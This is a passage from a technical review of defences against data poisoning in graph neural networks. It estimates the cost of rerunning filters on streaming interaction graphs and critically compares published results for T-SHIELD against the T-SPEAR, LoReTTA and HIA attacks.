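The running times in earlier sections are for single runs on fixed graphs. To estimate the time for repeated runs, we have to work out what each method must recompute when an edge arrives, then multiply the time this takes by the number of new edges.

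### One new edge in each method

Suppose a graph with $N$ nodes and $E$ edges gains an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$.

When an edge $(u, v)$ arrives, GCN-Jaccard only has to compare the features of $u$ and $v$, because no other edge's score changes. If a node's features change later, the filter has to rescore that node's edges.

In GNNGuard, the new neighbour changes how $u$ and $v$ divide their weights, and the effect spreads in later layers. For ordinary message passing with a plain sum, average or maximum, Lu and colleagues state that after one edge changes, only nodes within $\ell - 1$ steps of the edge's ends need new values in layer $\ell$. If $u$ and $v$ have four other neighbours each, as in an average part of Cora, a two-layer network recomputes two nodes in the first layer and about ten in the second. Changes reach further in GNNGuard, because its pruning decision for an edge uses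 the weights at both ends. They also reach further in a GCN, because its weights depend on how many edges each neighbour has.

A neighbourhood can also be large. In the Wikipedia stream, 8,227 users made 157,474 edits to 1,000 pages, an average of 157 edits per page and 19 per user. One new edit affects the page, everyone who has edited it, and all the other pages those people have edited.

In GCN-SVD, a new edge can change the approximate weight of every pair of nodes, so the update can't be limited to a neighbourhood of that edge. A full decomposition takes work proportional to $N^3$, but the defence needs only the $r$ largest components. *Implicit SVD for Graph Representation Learning* (2021) gives a method that finds them in time proportional to the size of the graph, without building the full matrix. For ten components on OGB-arXiv, which has 1.2 million edges, each pass over the edges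 takes about 23 million multiplications, while $N^3$ is about $5 \times 10^{15}$.

Pro-GNN must relearn both the graph and the classifier when new edges arrive. *β-GNN* (Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pro-GNN's time scales as $N^3$ per round and its memory as $N^2$, and that it took almost two days on Squirrel, a graph of 5,201 Wikipedia pages.

In KCES, a new edge between $u$ and $v$ changes the Gram matrix's rows for $u$, $v$ and their neighbours. Because the scores depend on the matrix's inverse, every score can change. The new edge may also move nodes between clusters. The 2025 algorithm from Jia and colleagues inverts the matrix once per edge, so a full rerun takes about $E \times N^3$ operations.

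An exact rerun of Spade has to repeat the training, rebuild the graph of similar representations and solve the whole-graph eigenvalue problem again. Wang uses an approximate search to build the graph of similar representations in about $N \log N$ operations.

Lee and Park trained GPR-GAE for 2,000 rounds, but a new edge requires only purifying the graph again. Each of the five purification rounds reaches seven steps, so the edge can affect weights up to 35 steps away, which covers every weight in most graphs.

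| Method | What one new edge can change | Work for a full rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | its own score | one comparison per edge |
| GNNGuard | weights near both ends, spreading with each layer | one comparison per edge and layer |
| GCN-SVD | every weight | $N^3$, or about $E \cdot r$ per pass for $r$ components |
| Pro-GNN | every weight, and the classifier | $N^3$ in every round of training |
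| KCES (2025) | every score | $E \cdot N^3$ |
| Spade | every score | training, $N \log N$, and an eigenvalue problem |
| GPR-GAE | weights up to 35 steps away | $K \cdot E \cdot Z^2$ in each of five rounds |

In the last row, $K$ is the seven steps and $Z$ is the length of the vectors that describe nodes and edges.

### Memory

Some methods fail on a large graph before time becomes an issue. A table with one 32-bit number for every pair of nodes in OGB-arXiv takes

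$$169{,}343^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 115 \text{ GB}$$

GCN-SVD ran out of memory on Lee and Park's 80 GB graphics card. Pro-GNN also needs a gradient for each entry of the adjacency matrix, which doubles the memory required before the decomposition begins. A list of only the existing edges takes about 28 MB. GPR-GAE works from such a list, and Lee and Park say a 24 GB card is enough for it on this graph.

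The idea behind GCN-SVD doesn't require the dense table. A program can pass messages by multiplying with the components one after another, and ten components of OGB-arXiv take only about 7 MB. The standard streams are small enough that storing the full table isn't a problem. For Wikipedia's 9,227 nodes, it takes 0.34 GB.

### Reruns on a real stream

The Wikipedia stream covers about 31 days, with an edit every 17 seconds on average. Filtering after every interaction takes 157,474 runs, while filtering after every 200 interactions takes 788, or about one every 57 minutes.

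Multiplying these counts by the times that Jia, Ma and colleagues reported for Pubmed in the published version of KCES gives a rough estimate of the total time. Each reported time includes 200 rounds of training. Pubmed has about twice as many nodes as the Wikipedia stream but fewer edges.

| Method | One run on Pubmed | After every interaction | After every 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | 3.5 seconds | 6.4 days | 46 minutes |
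| KCES (2026) | 6.4 seconds | 12 days | 1.4 hours |
| GCN-SVD | 6.6 seconds | 12 days | 1.4 hours |
| GNNGuard | 415 seconds | 2.1 years | 3.8 days |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 seconds | 37 years | 67 days |

If a total is below 31 days, one machine could keep up on average, though it would fall behind during busy periods. By this estimate, GCN-SVD could run after every edit and GNNGuard after every batch. Pro-GNN would fall behind even with batches of 200.

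Most of GNNGuard's running time is training, because it recomputes its edge weights in each of the 200 rounds. A trained model needs only one pass, which takes about two seconds at this rate. A defender who doesn't retrain the classifier could therefore run GNNGuard after every edit too.

Whether a defense can keep up also depends on how often edges arrive. In the MOOC stream, an interaction arrives every 6.3 seconds on average, so GCN-SVD would fall slightly behind if it were rerun after each one. In Bitcoin-OTC, the average gap between trust ratings is 75 minutes, which is enough time to retrain GNNGuard after each rating.

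These figures could easily be wrong by a large factor. Alchihabi and colleagues measured 67 seconds per round for Pro-GNN on Cora, while the Pubmed figure works out at 37 seconds per round, even though Pubmed has eight times as many nodes. The estimate also covers only running time, not whether each filter can be used on the data. GCN-Jaccard and KCES need node features, but the features in the Wikipedia stream describe the edits rather than the users or pages.

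*GARNET* (2022) gives more direct evidence for large graphs. GNNGuard took more than two hours on ogbn-arxiv (the same graph as OGB-arXiv) and more than 11 hours on ogbn-products, which is larger. Pro-GNN and a low-rank filter built on the full matrix both ran out of memory. At this scale, "prohibitive" fairly describes rerunning any of Lee and colleagues' three examples, including training, at every interaction.

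### How long a false edge stays active

A defender who can't rerun the filter after every edge can do it on a schedule. Suppose a run starts every $T$ hours and takes $C$ hours. A false edge that arrives at a random moment waits $T/2$ hours on average for the next run to start, then another $C$ hours for the result:

$$\text{average time active} = \frac{T}{2} + C, \qquad \text{machines in use} = \frac{C}{T}$$

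An edge that arrives just after a run begins waits the longest, $T + C$, where $T$ is the time between the starts of runs and $C$ is the time each run takes. If $C$ is larger than $T$, runs overlap and need several machines.

On ogbn-arxiv, GNNGuard took about 2 hours and GARNET, a faster low-rank method, took 40 minutes. With these values of $C$, the trade-off is:

| Time between runs | GNNGuard: average time active | Machines | GARNET: average time active | Machines |
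|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14 hours | 0.08 | 12.7 hours | 0.03 |
| 6 hours | 5 hours | 0.33 | 3.7 hours | 0.11 |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 1 | 1.7 hours | 0.33 |
| 40 minutes | 2.3 hours | 3 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 2.1 hours | 12 | 45 minutes | 4 |

Running the filter more often shortens the delay a lot at first, then hardly at all, because the delay can't fall below $C$. Going from a run every 40 minutes to one every 10 takes four times as many machines and cuts the delay by 15 minutes. A faster filter reduces both the delay and the number of machines.

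If each false edge does a fixed amount of harm per hour, there is a best interval. Let $b$ be the number of false edges per hour, $h$ the harm each does per hour, and $p$ the price of an hour of computing. The total cost per hour is $bh(T/2 + C) + pC/T$, which is lowest at

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2pC}{bh}}$$

If one false edge arrives a day, harm is $6 an hour and computing costs $3 an hour, the best interval between runs is about 7 hours for GNNGuard and 4 hours for GARNET. In practice, $h$ is hard to estimate, and an attacker may add many edges at once.

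A defender could also keep new edges out of message passing until a run has checked them. This prevents false edges from doing harm while they wait, but it also delays genuine edges by $T/2 + C$ hours. That is a poor tradeoff for a fraud detector, which depends on recent payments.

### Thresholds that drift and edges that return

Lee and colleagues' second objection to static defences is that a normal edge may become adversarial over time, and a static defence can't adapt to the change. Faster computation doesn't solve this problem. For example, a person who changes jobs may have little in common with old contacts, although those edges were genuine when they formed.

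New edges can also lower the score of an old edge. In an earlier example, GNNGuard gave a node's two neighbours weights of 1/3 each, although their similarity to it was only 0.1. If a third neighbour arrives with a similarity of 0.9, the weights of the first two fall to 0.07, even though their similarity is still 0.1.

Filters that delete a fixed share of edges have a related problem. If a filter deletes the top 20% of 1,000 edges, it removes 200. Suppose 100 unusual new edges then arrive and score higher than all the others. The filter now deletes 220 of the 1,100 edges, including the 100 new ones, so 80 of the edges it deleted earlier come back, and some of those may be false.

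A defender therefore has to store every edge, including the deleted ones, and start each run from the full record. A filter that started from its own previous output would delete 20% of the remaining edges each time, leaving only 11% of the original edges after ten runs. Starting from the full record also means the filter can restore wrongly deleted edges when later edges support them.

A filter's settings also need retuning as the stream changes. For TGN-SVD, Lee and colleagues chose 100 components on Wikipedia, 80 on MOOC and 30 on UCI, and the best cut-off for TGN-Cosine was twice as high on MOOC as on the other streams. They chose these values by testing on streams they had attacked themselves. A defender would have to retune without knowing which recent interactions are false.

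A trained purifier such as GPR-GAE also becomes outdated, because as the graph changes, it becomes less like the clean graph the purifier was trained on. To retrain the purifier, the defender has to find another clean graph.

There is little evidence on how much accuracy a filter loses as it goes out of date. Under the same 30% attack, TGN-SVD lowered TGN's MRR on Wikipedia from 60.0 to 58.1 but raised it on UCI from 41.6 to 46.5. Lee and colleagues blame the failures on the fact that a single decomposition can't follow changes in an edge's reliability. They may be right, but they didn't test a decomposition recomputed during the stream. TGN-SVD also changes only the training loss and leaves the false interactions in message passing, which could equally explain its weak results.

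### Retraining and absorbed interactions

Deleting a false edge from the record doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it. Zügner and Günnemann showed this by testing poisoned weights on a clean graph. If the system keeps learning from new interactions, any false edge active during an update can damage the weights, and the defender has to retrain from a point before the edge arrived.

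Retraining TGN takes much longer than retraining a small GCN. Lee and colleagues trained on the first 70% of each stream, in batches of 600, for up to 100 rounds. On Wikipedia, this takes as many as 18,400 updates.

TGN's node memories also keep the effects of a false interaction, so they need a separate repair. The defender has to restore a copy of the memories saved before the false interaction, then replay every interaction since that copy except the false one.

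On a small stream, this takes little storage and computation if the defender finds the edge quickly. Lee and colleagues used 100 numbers per node, so a copy of all the memories for Wikipedia takes about 3.7 MB. Saving a copy after every 200 interactions would take 2.9 GB for the whole month. The stream has about 210 interactions an hour, so the model has to replay about 630 interactions if a false edge stays active for three hours, and about 35,000 if it stays active for a week. Predictions that the model made in the meantime stay wrong, and someone may already have acted on them.

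It is unclear how much of the total damage comes from memory. Lee and colleagues say that their attack, T-SPEAR, which adds interactions a model considers unlikely, is particularly effective against TGN and JODIE because both keep a memory for each node. On MOOC, however, the attack lowered JODIE's MRR by 39% but TGN's by only 22%, about the same as for TGAT (21%) and DySAT (22%), which have no memory. A model without memory avoids the replay, but these results suggest it isn't necessarily safer.

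### Updating instead of rerunning

For methods with local effects, the obvious remedy is to recompute only the affected neighbourhood. Lu and colleagues do this in their verification tool, which has to examine many versions of a graph that differ by one edge. The tool stores every node's values at every layer and updates only those near the changed edge, stopping along any path where a node's value hasn't changed. The same update works for an arriving edge, and for ordinary message passing the result is exact. Lu and colleagues use it to check predictions and haven't tested it as part of a defence under attack.

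Low-rank methods can update an old decomposition. A new edge changes only two entries of the adjacency matrix. The standard technique adds two directions to the $r$ stored ones, solves a problem of size $r + 2$, and keeps the $r$ strongest components. For OGB-arXiv with ten components, this takes about 20 million operations.

The technique can make the defence discard a new community if its edges arrive one at a time. Suppose 20 new accounts join a network and all connect to each other. Together, their 190 edges form a pattern with a strength of 19, which GCN-SVD would keep if its weakest stored component had a strength of 5. But if the edges arrive one at a time, each has a strength of only 1, and the update discards it before the next arrives. The community never appears in the filtered graph, however large it grows. The defender can avoid this by adding edges in large batches or by periodically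 recomputing the decomposition from the full record.

Spade allows a similar shortcut. If the network's representations stay fixed, the old eigenvectors $v_i$ give an immediate estimate of the new edge's score. Scaled so that $v_i^{\top} L_Y v_i = 1$, they also show how much the edge disturbs the old solution, because to a first approximation each eigenvalue rises by

$$\Delta\zeta_i \approx \left(v_i(u) - v_i(v)\right)^2$$

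The Spade score adds up these same squared differences. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the edges with the highest scores, which are the ones the filter is meant to find. It would work better for choosing which edges to check fully than for choosing which to delete.

More evidence supports making a single run faster. *GARNET* reports that its method ran up to 14.7 times as fast as earlier low-rank defences because it produces a sparse graph once, before training. Under an attack built for large graphs, it improved on the other defences' accuracy by up to 16.13%. GPR-GAE saves memory by processing the edges in batches, which Lee and Park report doesn't change its results. It also kept more accuracy than competing methods under a transferred attack on OGB-arXiv. Both tests used fixed graphs, so they show that one run is feasible and useful on a large graph, but not how well either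 method would work after weeks of new edges.

Batching interactions is the simplest remedy, and temporal models already do it. Running the filter once every 200 interactions, instead of after each one, divides the number of runs by 200, and each decomposition then captures patterns that no single edge shows. But with GCN-SVD on Wikipedia, a false edge would stay active for about half an hour on average, while around 100 other interactions arrived.

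A defender could also run a slow filter only when there are signs of an attack. Aslan and colleagues combine a graph neural network with a network that uses only node features, and learn a weight, $\beta$, for the graph's share of the prediction. $\beta$ tends to differ from its clean-graph value when an attack makes the edges less useful, and they suggest using this difference as a warning. In their tests on fixed graphs, the values for clean and attacked graphs were distinguishable in most cases. When Nettack made five changes to each target on Pubmed, combining the two networks raised accuracy from 68.9% for a GCN alone to 83.1%, though the features alone gave 85.8%. On a stream, $\beta$ might also shift because the graph had changed without any attack, and the model has to train on the new edges before the warning appears.

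## Filtering a stream of interactions: T-SHIELD and its later test

A temporal graph neural network trained for link prediction already estimates how likely each interaction is, so a defender can filter with that estimate instead of rerunning a static method. T-SHIELD, which Lee and colleagues proposed in *Spear and Shield*, works this way. In its original tests on Wikipedia, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to false interactions. In a later test against LoReTTA, an attack that also deletes genuine interactions, the same model did far worse with T-SHIELD than without it. The published results don't show whether T-SHIELD's design or the way the later team ran it caused the drop.

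### Using the model's own link predictor

T-SHIELD is built on TGN, whose link predictor takes the representations of two nodes at time $t$ and returns a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{y}_{uvt} = \mathrm{clf}\left(h_u(t),\, h_v(t)\right)$$

Training pushes this score up for interactions in the stream $\mathcal{E}$, and down when the model pairs the same node with a random partner $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}} = -\sum_{(u,v,t)\in\mathcal{E}} \Big(\log \hat{y}_{uvt} + \mathbb{E}_{n}\log\left(1-\hat{y}_{unt}\right)\Big)$$

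A false interaction can therefore do harm both by giving the predictor a wrong example of a link and by changing the memories of both nodes. T-SHIELD prevents both by dropping every interaction that scores below a threshold $\tau$ and training on the remaining stream $\mathcal{E}_c$.

A fixed threshold would work badly. Early in training the scores mean little, so a high threshold would delete many genuine interactions, while later a low threshold would let false ones through. Lee and colleagues therefore raise the threshold from $\tau_s$ to $\tau_e$ along a cosine curve. In its usual form, the threshold after $n$ of $N$ rounds is

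$$\tau(n) = \tau_e - \frac{\tau_e-\tau_s}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi n}{N}\right)$$

On Wikipedia the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9. This formula gives 0.64 after a quarter of the training, 0.75 halfway through and 0.86 after three quarters.

Some false interactions will pass the filter, so T-SHIELD also penalises sudden changes in a node's representation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tmp}} = -\sum_{(u,v,t)\in\mathcal{E}_c}\;\sum_{i\in\{u,v\}} e^{-\theta\,(t-t_i^-)}\,\mathrm{sim}\left(h_i(t),\,h_i(t_i^-)\right)$$

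Here $t_i^-$ is the time of node $i$'s previous interaction and sim is the cosine similarity. The model minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{E}_c} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tmp}}$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.05 or 0.1. The exponential weakens the penalty after a long gap, when a node may really have changed.

With $\theta$ set to 0.01, the penalty may fade too quickly to have much effect. If the model measures time in seconds, as the reported length of the Wikipedia stream suggests, the weight falls to 0.55 after one minute and to 0.002 after ten. The average Wikipedia page goes almost five hours between edits, so the penalty would matter only during bursts of activity.

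The work for one pass over the stream is

$$O\left((C_{\mathrm{TGN}} + C_{\mathrm{clf}} + d)\,|\mathcal{E}|\right)$$

where $C_{\mathrm{TGN}}$ is the work of computing one node's representation, $C_{\mathrm{clf}}$ that of scoring one pair, and $d$ the length of a representation. T-SHIELD computes the representations once to score the interactions and again to train on those it keeps. It therefore needs at most about twice the computation that TGN needs to make its predictions, and the total grows in proportion to the number of interactions. No separate filter has to run again when an interaction arrives.

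### T-SPEAR and its limits on conspicuousness

Lee and colleagues tested T-SHIELD mainly against T-SPEAR, a poisoning attack of their own that only adds interactions. The attacker can see the whole stream but doesn't know the target model. The attacker trains a stand-in TGN and adds interactions that it considers very unlikely. Four limits keep the attack from being obvious:

- **Number.** The false interactions can't exceed a set share of the genuine ones.
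- **Timing.** Their timestamps follow the same distribution as the genuine ones, so they don't create unusual peaks.
- **Recent activity.** Both nodes must have appeared in the last 1,200 interactions, which on Wikipedia cover about six hours. A dormant account never suddenly becomes active.
- **Spread.** No node can receive more than a small number of false interactions at a time.

The limit on spread also helps the attacker. When Lee and colleagues simply took the least likely pairs, the same few nodes recurred, and the attack could damage predictions about those nodes without affecting overall performance much.

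None of these limits concerns the likelihood a model assigns to an interaction, which is what T-SHIELD checks. T-SPEAR adds the kind of interactions that T-SHIELD removes, those that a TGN scores low. This makes T-SPEAR an unusually favourable test for T-SHIELD, and close to the opposite of an adaptive attack.

The second attack joined random nodes under the same four limits. It didn't select pairs for their low scores, but it also favored T-SHIELD, because the predictor learns during training to give random pairs low scores. Lee and colleagues didn't test false interactions chosen to score above the threshold, which would have been a harder test.

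### T-SHIELD's original tests

Lee and colleagues split each stream by time, using the first 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. They added false interactions to all three parts but measured the score only on genuine interactions, including any that the filter would have dropped. The table gives the MRR of TGN, averaged over five runs, when T-SPEAR added false interactions equal in number to 30% of the genuine ones.

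| Stream | No attack, no defence | No defence | TGN-SVD | TGN-Cosine | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 48.3 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 43.2 | 47.2 |

T-SHIELD regained 16.1 of the 20.5 points lost to the attack on Wikipedia, and 5.7 of the 13.6 lost on MOOC. The attack did little damage on the other two streams, so there was less to recover. Against random interactions at the same budget, T-SHIELD raised the MRR from 66.0 to 76.5 on Wikipedia and from 55.4 to 58.4 on MOOC.

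T-SHIELD improved on plain TGN by an average of 11.2% under T-SPEAR and 5.3% under the random attack, across Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI at budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. The paper's abstract gives 11.2% as the largest gain, but the gain on Wikipedia at a 30% budget was 27%. Without the smoothness penalty, the filter's average gains were 11.0% and 5.1%, so nearly all the benefit came from dropping interactions.

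Lee and colleagues also measured how well the scores separate false interactions from genuine ones, using the AUROC. This is the probability that a random genuine interaction scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. At a 30% budget the results were:

| Attack | Method | Wikipedia | MOOC | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TGN-Cosine | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.495 |
| Random | T-SHIELD | 0.850 | 0.709 | 0.534 |
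| T-SPEAR | TGN-Cosine | 0.474 | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| T-SPEAR | T-SHIELD | 0.864 | 0.674 | 0.620 |

Detection was good only on Wikipedia. At an AUROC of about 0.6, a filter might catch 60% of the false interactions while wrongly dropping 40% of the genuine ones. In a stream of 1,000 genuine and 300 false interactions, it would drop 400 genuine and 180 false. With scores this weak, any threshold either keeps most of the false interactions or drops many of the genuine ones.

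T-SHIELD and TGN-SVD nevertheless both raised the MRR on UCI above its value on the clean stream. Removing false interactions can't be the whole explanation, since a perfect filter would only restore the clean stream. The defences may have kept the model from fitting accidental patterns in a small stream. Running T-SHIELD without an attack would test this, but Lee and colleagues didn't do so.

The results under attack allow a rough estimate of T-SHIELD's effect on a clean stream. On Wikipedia, T-SHIELD scored 77.1, 76.9 and 76.1 as T-SPEAR's budget rose from 10% to 30%. Fitting a line to these scores and extending it to a budget of zero gives about 77.7, almost three points below an undefended TGN on clean data. The same method gives a loss of about half a point on MOOC.

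The two adapted static methods did worse than T-SHIELD on Wikipedia and MOOC. TGN-SVD uses a single decomposition, so its results measure its accuracy but not the computation that repeated runs would need. The decomposition also means that the weight of an early interaction can depend on later ones, which a live filter wouldn't have seen. On Wikipedia, TGN-Cosine's AUROC of 0.474 means that users and pages in false interactions had slightly more similar representations than those in genuine ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is unsuitable for streams whose interactions always join two different kinds of node.

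Lee and colleagues say T-SHIELD needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but they chose its thresholds using streams they had poisoned with the same two attacks. The validation score for this choice covered only the interactions the filter kept. This could favour strict thresholds, since dropping hard-to-predict interactions raises the average score.

### LoReTTA: deleting and replacing interactions

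T-SPEAR leaves every genuine interaction in place. In *LORETTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack, LoReTTA, that removes influential interactions and replaces them with false ones. They tried 16 ways to choose which interactions to remove. Some rank interactions by the importance of the nodes they join, and others detect when node importance shifts sharply across the network. The replacements join recently active nodes that have never interacted with each other, and keep each node's total number of interactions nearly unchanged.

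LoReTTA doesn't need a stand-in model, so it takes less computing time than T-SPEAR. Preparing the attack on Wikipedia took 370 seconds, compared with 4,299 seconds for T-SPEAR, which includes training its stand-in model. Pal and colleagues also assume an attacker with less access, who changes only the training part of the stream and leaves the validation and test parts clean.

They tested T-SHIELD, TGN-SVD and TGN-Cosine against five versions of the attack with a 30% budget. In their table of defended results, they compare each score only with the MRR on clean data (80.5 on Wikipedia and 44.2 on UCI). It is more useful to compare it with the score of an undefended TGN under the same attack, which they report separately. The table below includes both the defended and undefended scores.

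| Stream | How LoReTTA chose what to remove | No defence | TGN-SVD | TGN-Cosine | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | number of edges at each end | 66.2 | 41.0 | 27.6 | 10.3 |
| Wikipedia | PageRank of the nodes | 66.5 | 40.3 | 27.6 | 11.0 |
| Wikipedia | importance of the edge over time | 67.5 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| Wikipedia | shifts in importance (cosine) | 54.1 | 46.0 | 17.9 | 9.6 |
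| Wikipedia | shifts in importance (Jaccard) | 55.2 | 48.9 | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| UCI | all five versions | 15.4–17.5 | 33.7–34.5 | 7.4–8.1 | 5.5–6.1 |

Every defence lowered the MRR on Wikipedia. The attack alone reduced TGN's score by 13 to 26 points, and adding T-SHIELD reduced it by another 44 to 56, leaving it at 10 to 11. TGN-SVD scored higher, at 40 to 49, but still lower than the attacked model with no defence.

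On UCI, a model with T-SHIELD hardly did better than guessing. If the true link is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, the expected MRR is

$$\frac{100}{101}\sum_{r=1}^{101}\frac{1}{r} \approx 5.1$$

TGN-SVD, by contrast, roughly doubled the undefended score on UCI. The two studies agree on this method, since Lee and colleagues had also found that it hurt on Wikipedia and helped on UCI under T-SPEAR. They disagree on T-SHIELD, which had the best result on Wikipedia in the earlier study and the worst in the later one.

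### Did the filter cause the collapse?

Pal and colleagues blame the filters for deleting genuine interactions. They found that, in most cases, about 30% of the dropped interactions were false. For T-SHIELD the share was 31% to 34% on Wikipedia and 29% to 42% on UCI.

The 30% figure is better than chance only if less than 30% of the stream was false. If LoReTTA replaced 30% of the training interactions, a filter that dropped interactions at random would do as well, and T-SHIELD's scores were almost useless on Wikipedia. The description of the attack supports this reading, but the formal definition of the budget counts removals and insertions together. Under that definition, only 15% of the stream would be false, and T-SHIELD would have done twice as well as chance.

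Even random dropping wouldn't explain an MRR of 10 unless the filter dropped a very large part of the stream. When Pal and colleagues used simple rules to delete 30% of Wikipedia's training interactions and added none, TGN still scored between 49 and 53. They don't report how many interactions T-SHIELD dropped.

The pattern across defences suggests that the model had too little data. On Wikipedia, TGN-SVD, which removes nothing from the stream, did the least harm, and the two methods that drop interactions did the most. T-SHIELD without its smoothness penalty scored between 9.1 and 11.3, about the same as the full version, so the penalty didn't cause the harm.

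The rising threshold could produce such a shortage because it climbs to 0.9 on schedule, regardless of the model's confidence. If an attack makes the stream harder to predict, genuine interactions score lower and more of them fall below the threshold. Once T-SHIELD drops an interaction, training no longer raises its score, while the random pairs in the loss keep pushing scores down. More interactions may then fall below the threshold in the next round. No one has tested whether this happened.

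T-SHIELD's scores on Wikipedia were also nearly the same under all five versions of the attack, although the scores without a defense differed by up to 13 points. If the details of the attack had caused the collapse, T-SHIELD's scores would probably have varied more, so a failure in the filter or its settings is a more likely explanation.

Several differences between the two studies could have contributed to the drop. Lee and colleagues poisoned the test part of the stream too, so a filter could still help by keeping false interactions out of TGN's memory. In the later study the test part was clean, so a filter could only remove genuine interactions if it was still running. This probably doesn't explain such a large drop by itself, because most interactions in the earlier test streams were also genuine, and T-SHIELD handled them.

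The thresholds matter more. Lee and colleagues tuned them for their own attacks and chose very different values for different streams. Pal and colleagues don't list the thresholds they used. Settings that suited a stream with added interactions might be much too strict for a stream that has also lost its most influential interactions.

The two set-ups may also not produce comparable scores. Pal and colleagues' clean scores for Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI match those of Lee and colleagues to the last digit, including the variation between runs, which suggests that they reused the earlier figures. But when they added random interactions to the training part of the stream, TGN scored 31.9 on MOOC and 30.9 on UCI. In the earlier study, it scored 55.4 and 42.5 under a random attack on the whole stream. Poisoning less of the stream should not do so much more damage, so TGN's true clean score in the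 later set-up may be lower than the one in the table.

The results on UCI contain another inconsistency. Under LoReTTA, an undefended TGN scored 34 to 36 when the attacker could see 80% of the training data, but 15 to 18 across the five versions in the table when the attacker could see all of it. Yet Pal and colleagues conclude from the partial-data tests that knowing more doesn't always help the attacker. TGN-SVD's score of about 34 is close to the undefended score in those tests, so it is hard to tell how much TGN-SVD helped.

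Two runs of T-SHIELD in the later set-up, one on the clean stream and one against T-SPEAR, would largely settle the question. If T-SHIELD still scored about 77 on clean Wikipedia data, the cause would be the deletions. If it fell to 10 there too, the cause would be the settings or the code. The paper includes neither run. It does show that T-SHIELD, as Pal and colleagues ran it, made an attacked model much worse, and a defender who copied published settings to a new stream could get the same result.

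Pal and colleagues also tried four anomaly detectors, which look for unusual edges in a stream without learning from labelled attacks. None had both precision (the share of flagged interactions that were false) and recall (the share of false interactions it flagged) above 0.7, and they call the attack practically undetectable. This is too strong for Wikipedia, where one detector, F-FADE, had a precision of 1.00 under all five versions, with a recall of 0.15 to 0.30. A defender who deleted what it flagged would remove up to 30% of the attack while losing almost no real interactions, and would know that an attack was under way. The results are somewhat optimistic, though, because Pal and colleagues set each detector's cut-off with a method that requires knowing which interactions are false.

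### What a filter can't put back

If $\mathcal{E}'$ is the set of deleted interactions and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ the set of false ones, the defender receives

$$(\mathcal{E}\setminus\mathcal{E}')\cup\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$$

A filter can only remove interactions, so it cannot restore deleted ones. A filter that makes no mistakes removes all of $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ and returns $\mathcal{E}\setminus\mathcal{E}'$. The damage that remains after filtering is therefore at least roughly the damage from deletion alone.

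That damage can be large. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the High Impact Attack (HIA), which also combines deletion and insertion. It concentrates on nodes that are gaining connections quickly or that link different communities. With a 30% budget on Wikipedia, HIA cut TGN's MRR from 80.5 to 46.3, while insertions alone cut it to 52.5 and deletions alone to 50.9. Across five streams and four models, HIA lowered MRR by an average of 35.6%, compared with 23.7% for T-SPEAR.

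Jeon and colleagues left testing defences for future work, so their results for HIA provide no direct evidence about T-SHIELD. Their comparison with T-SPEAR also needs care, because they say they poisoned only the training data, but their figure for T-SPEAR against TGN on Wikipedia, 60.0, matches the one Lee and colleagues measured after poisoning the whole stream. When Pal and colleagues ran T-SPEAR on the training data alone, TGN scored 69.8.

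HIA deletes interactions that a stand-in model scores as likely. T-SHIELD would keep these interactions, and they also help the model give high scores to later genuine ones. Suppose an editor changes the same page five times. After the first few edits, the model should give the next one a high score. If an attacker deletes the first four, the fifth looks like the editor's first contact with the page and may score below the threshold. T-SHIELD would then delete it too, leaving no record of the editor's genuine edits to that page.

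The effect of deletion depends on the stream. Pal and colleagues also tested Enron, a stream of company emails, where deleting 30% of the training interactions with simple rules raised TGN's MRR from 27.9 to between 41 and 54. They don't explain this result. LoReTTA, which combines deletion with replacement, lowered the MRR to between 12 and 20, so the false interactions probably caused much of the damage. An accurate filter could have helped.

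A second record of the same events, such as a backup or the other party's copy of a transaction, would be more useful for restoring missing interactions than pairs the model scores highly. The model would have to estimate when those pairs interacted, and it would learn little from adding them because they would mostly be ones it already predicted.

Deletion also requires more access than insertion. Anyone with an account can send a message or edit a page, but removing other people's past interactions from a training set usually requires access to the defender's stored data. An attack that only adds interactions is therefore more realistic for an outsider, so T-SHIELD's results against T-SPEAR are more relevant to that threat.

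### Rare but honest interactions

T-SHIELD's score measures how expected an interaction is, and honest people sometimes do unexpected things. The training loss shows how strict a given threshold is. Let $p$ be the probability that a user's next interaction is with a particular page, and $q$ the probability of picking that page as the random partner. An ideal predictor would give the pair the score

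$$\hat{y} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

An interaction scores 0.5 when it is as likely as a random choice and 0.9 when it is nine times as likely. Wikipedia's stream contains 1,000 pages, so if the training picks random partners evenly, $q$ is 0.1%. At the final threshold of 0.9, T-SHIELD would keep an edit only if the page had at least a 0.9% chance of being the next one the user edited. Suppose a user who normally edits physics articles corrects a spelling mistake on a page about fashion. If the chance of that edit was 0.1%, it scores 0.5, which is below even the starting threshold of 0.6.

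New users have a similar problem. At a user's first edit, TGN's memory of that user is empty, so the model has to rely mostly on the page. First edits make up about 5% of the interactions on Wikipedia. A real predictor may score some of them highly, for instance on a popular page, but the filter is more likely to drop them than a regular user's hundredth edit.

The thresholds Lee and colleagues chose fit this account. On Bitcoin-OTC, where a trader often rates someone for the first time, the best threshold rose only from 0 to 0.1. An ideal predictor would score an interaction below 0.1 only if it were less than a ninth as likely as a random pair, so the filter was nearly switched off.

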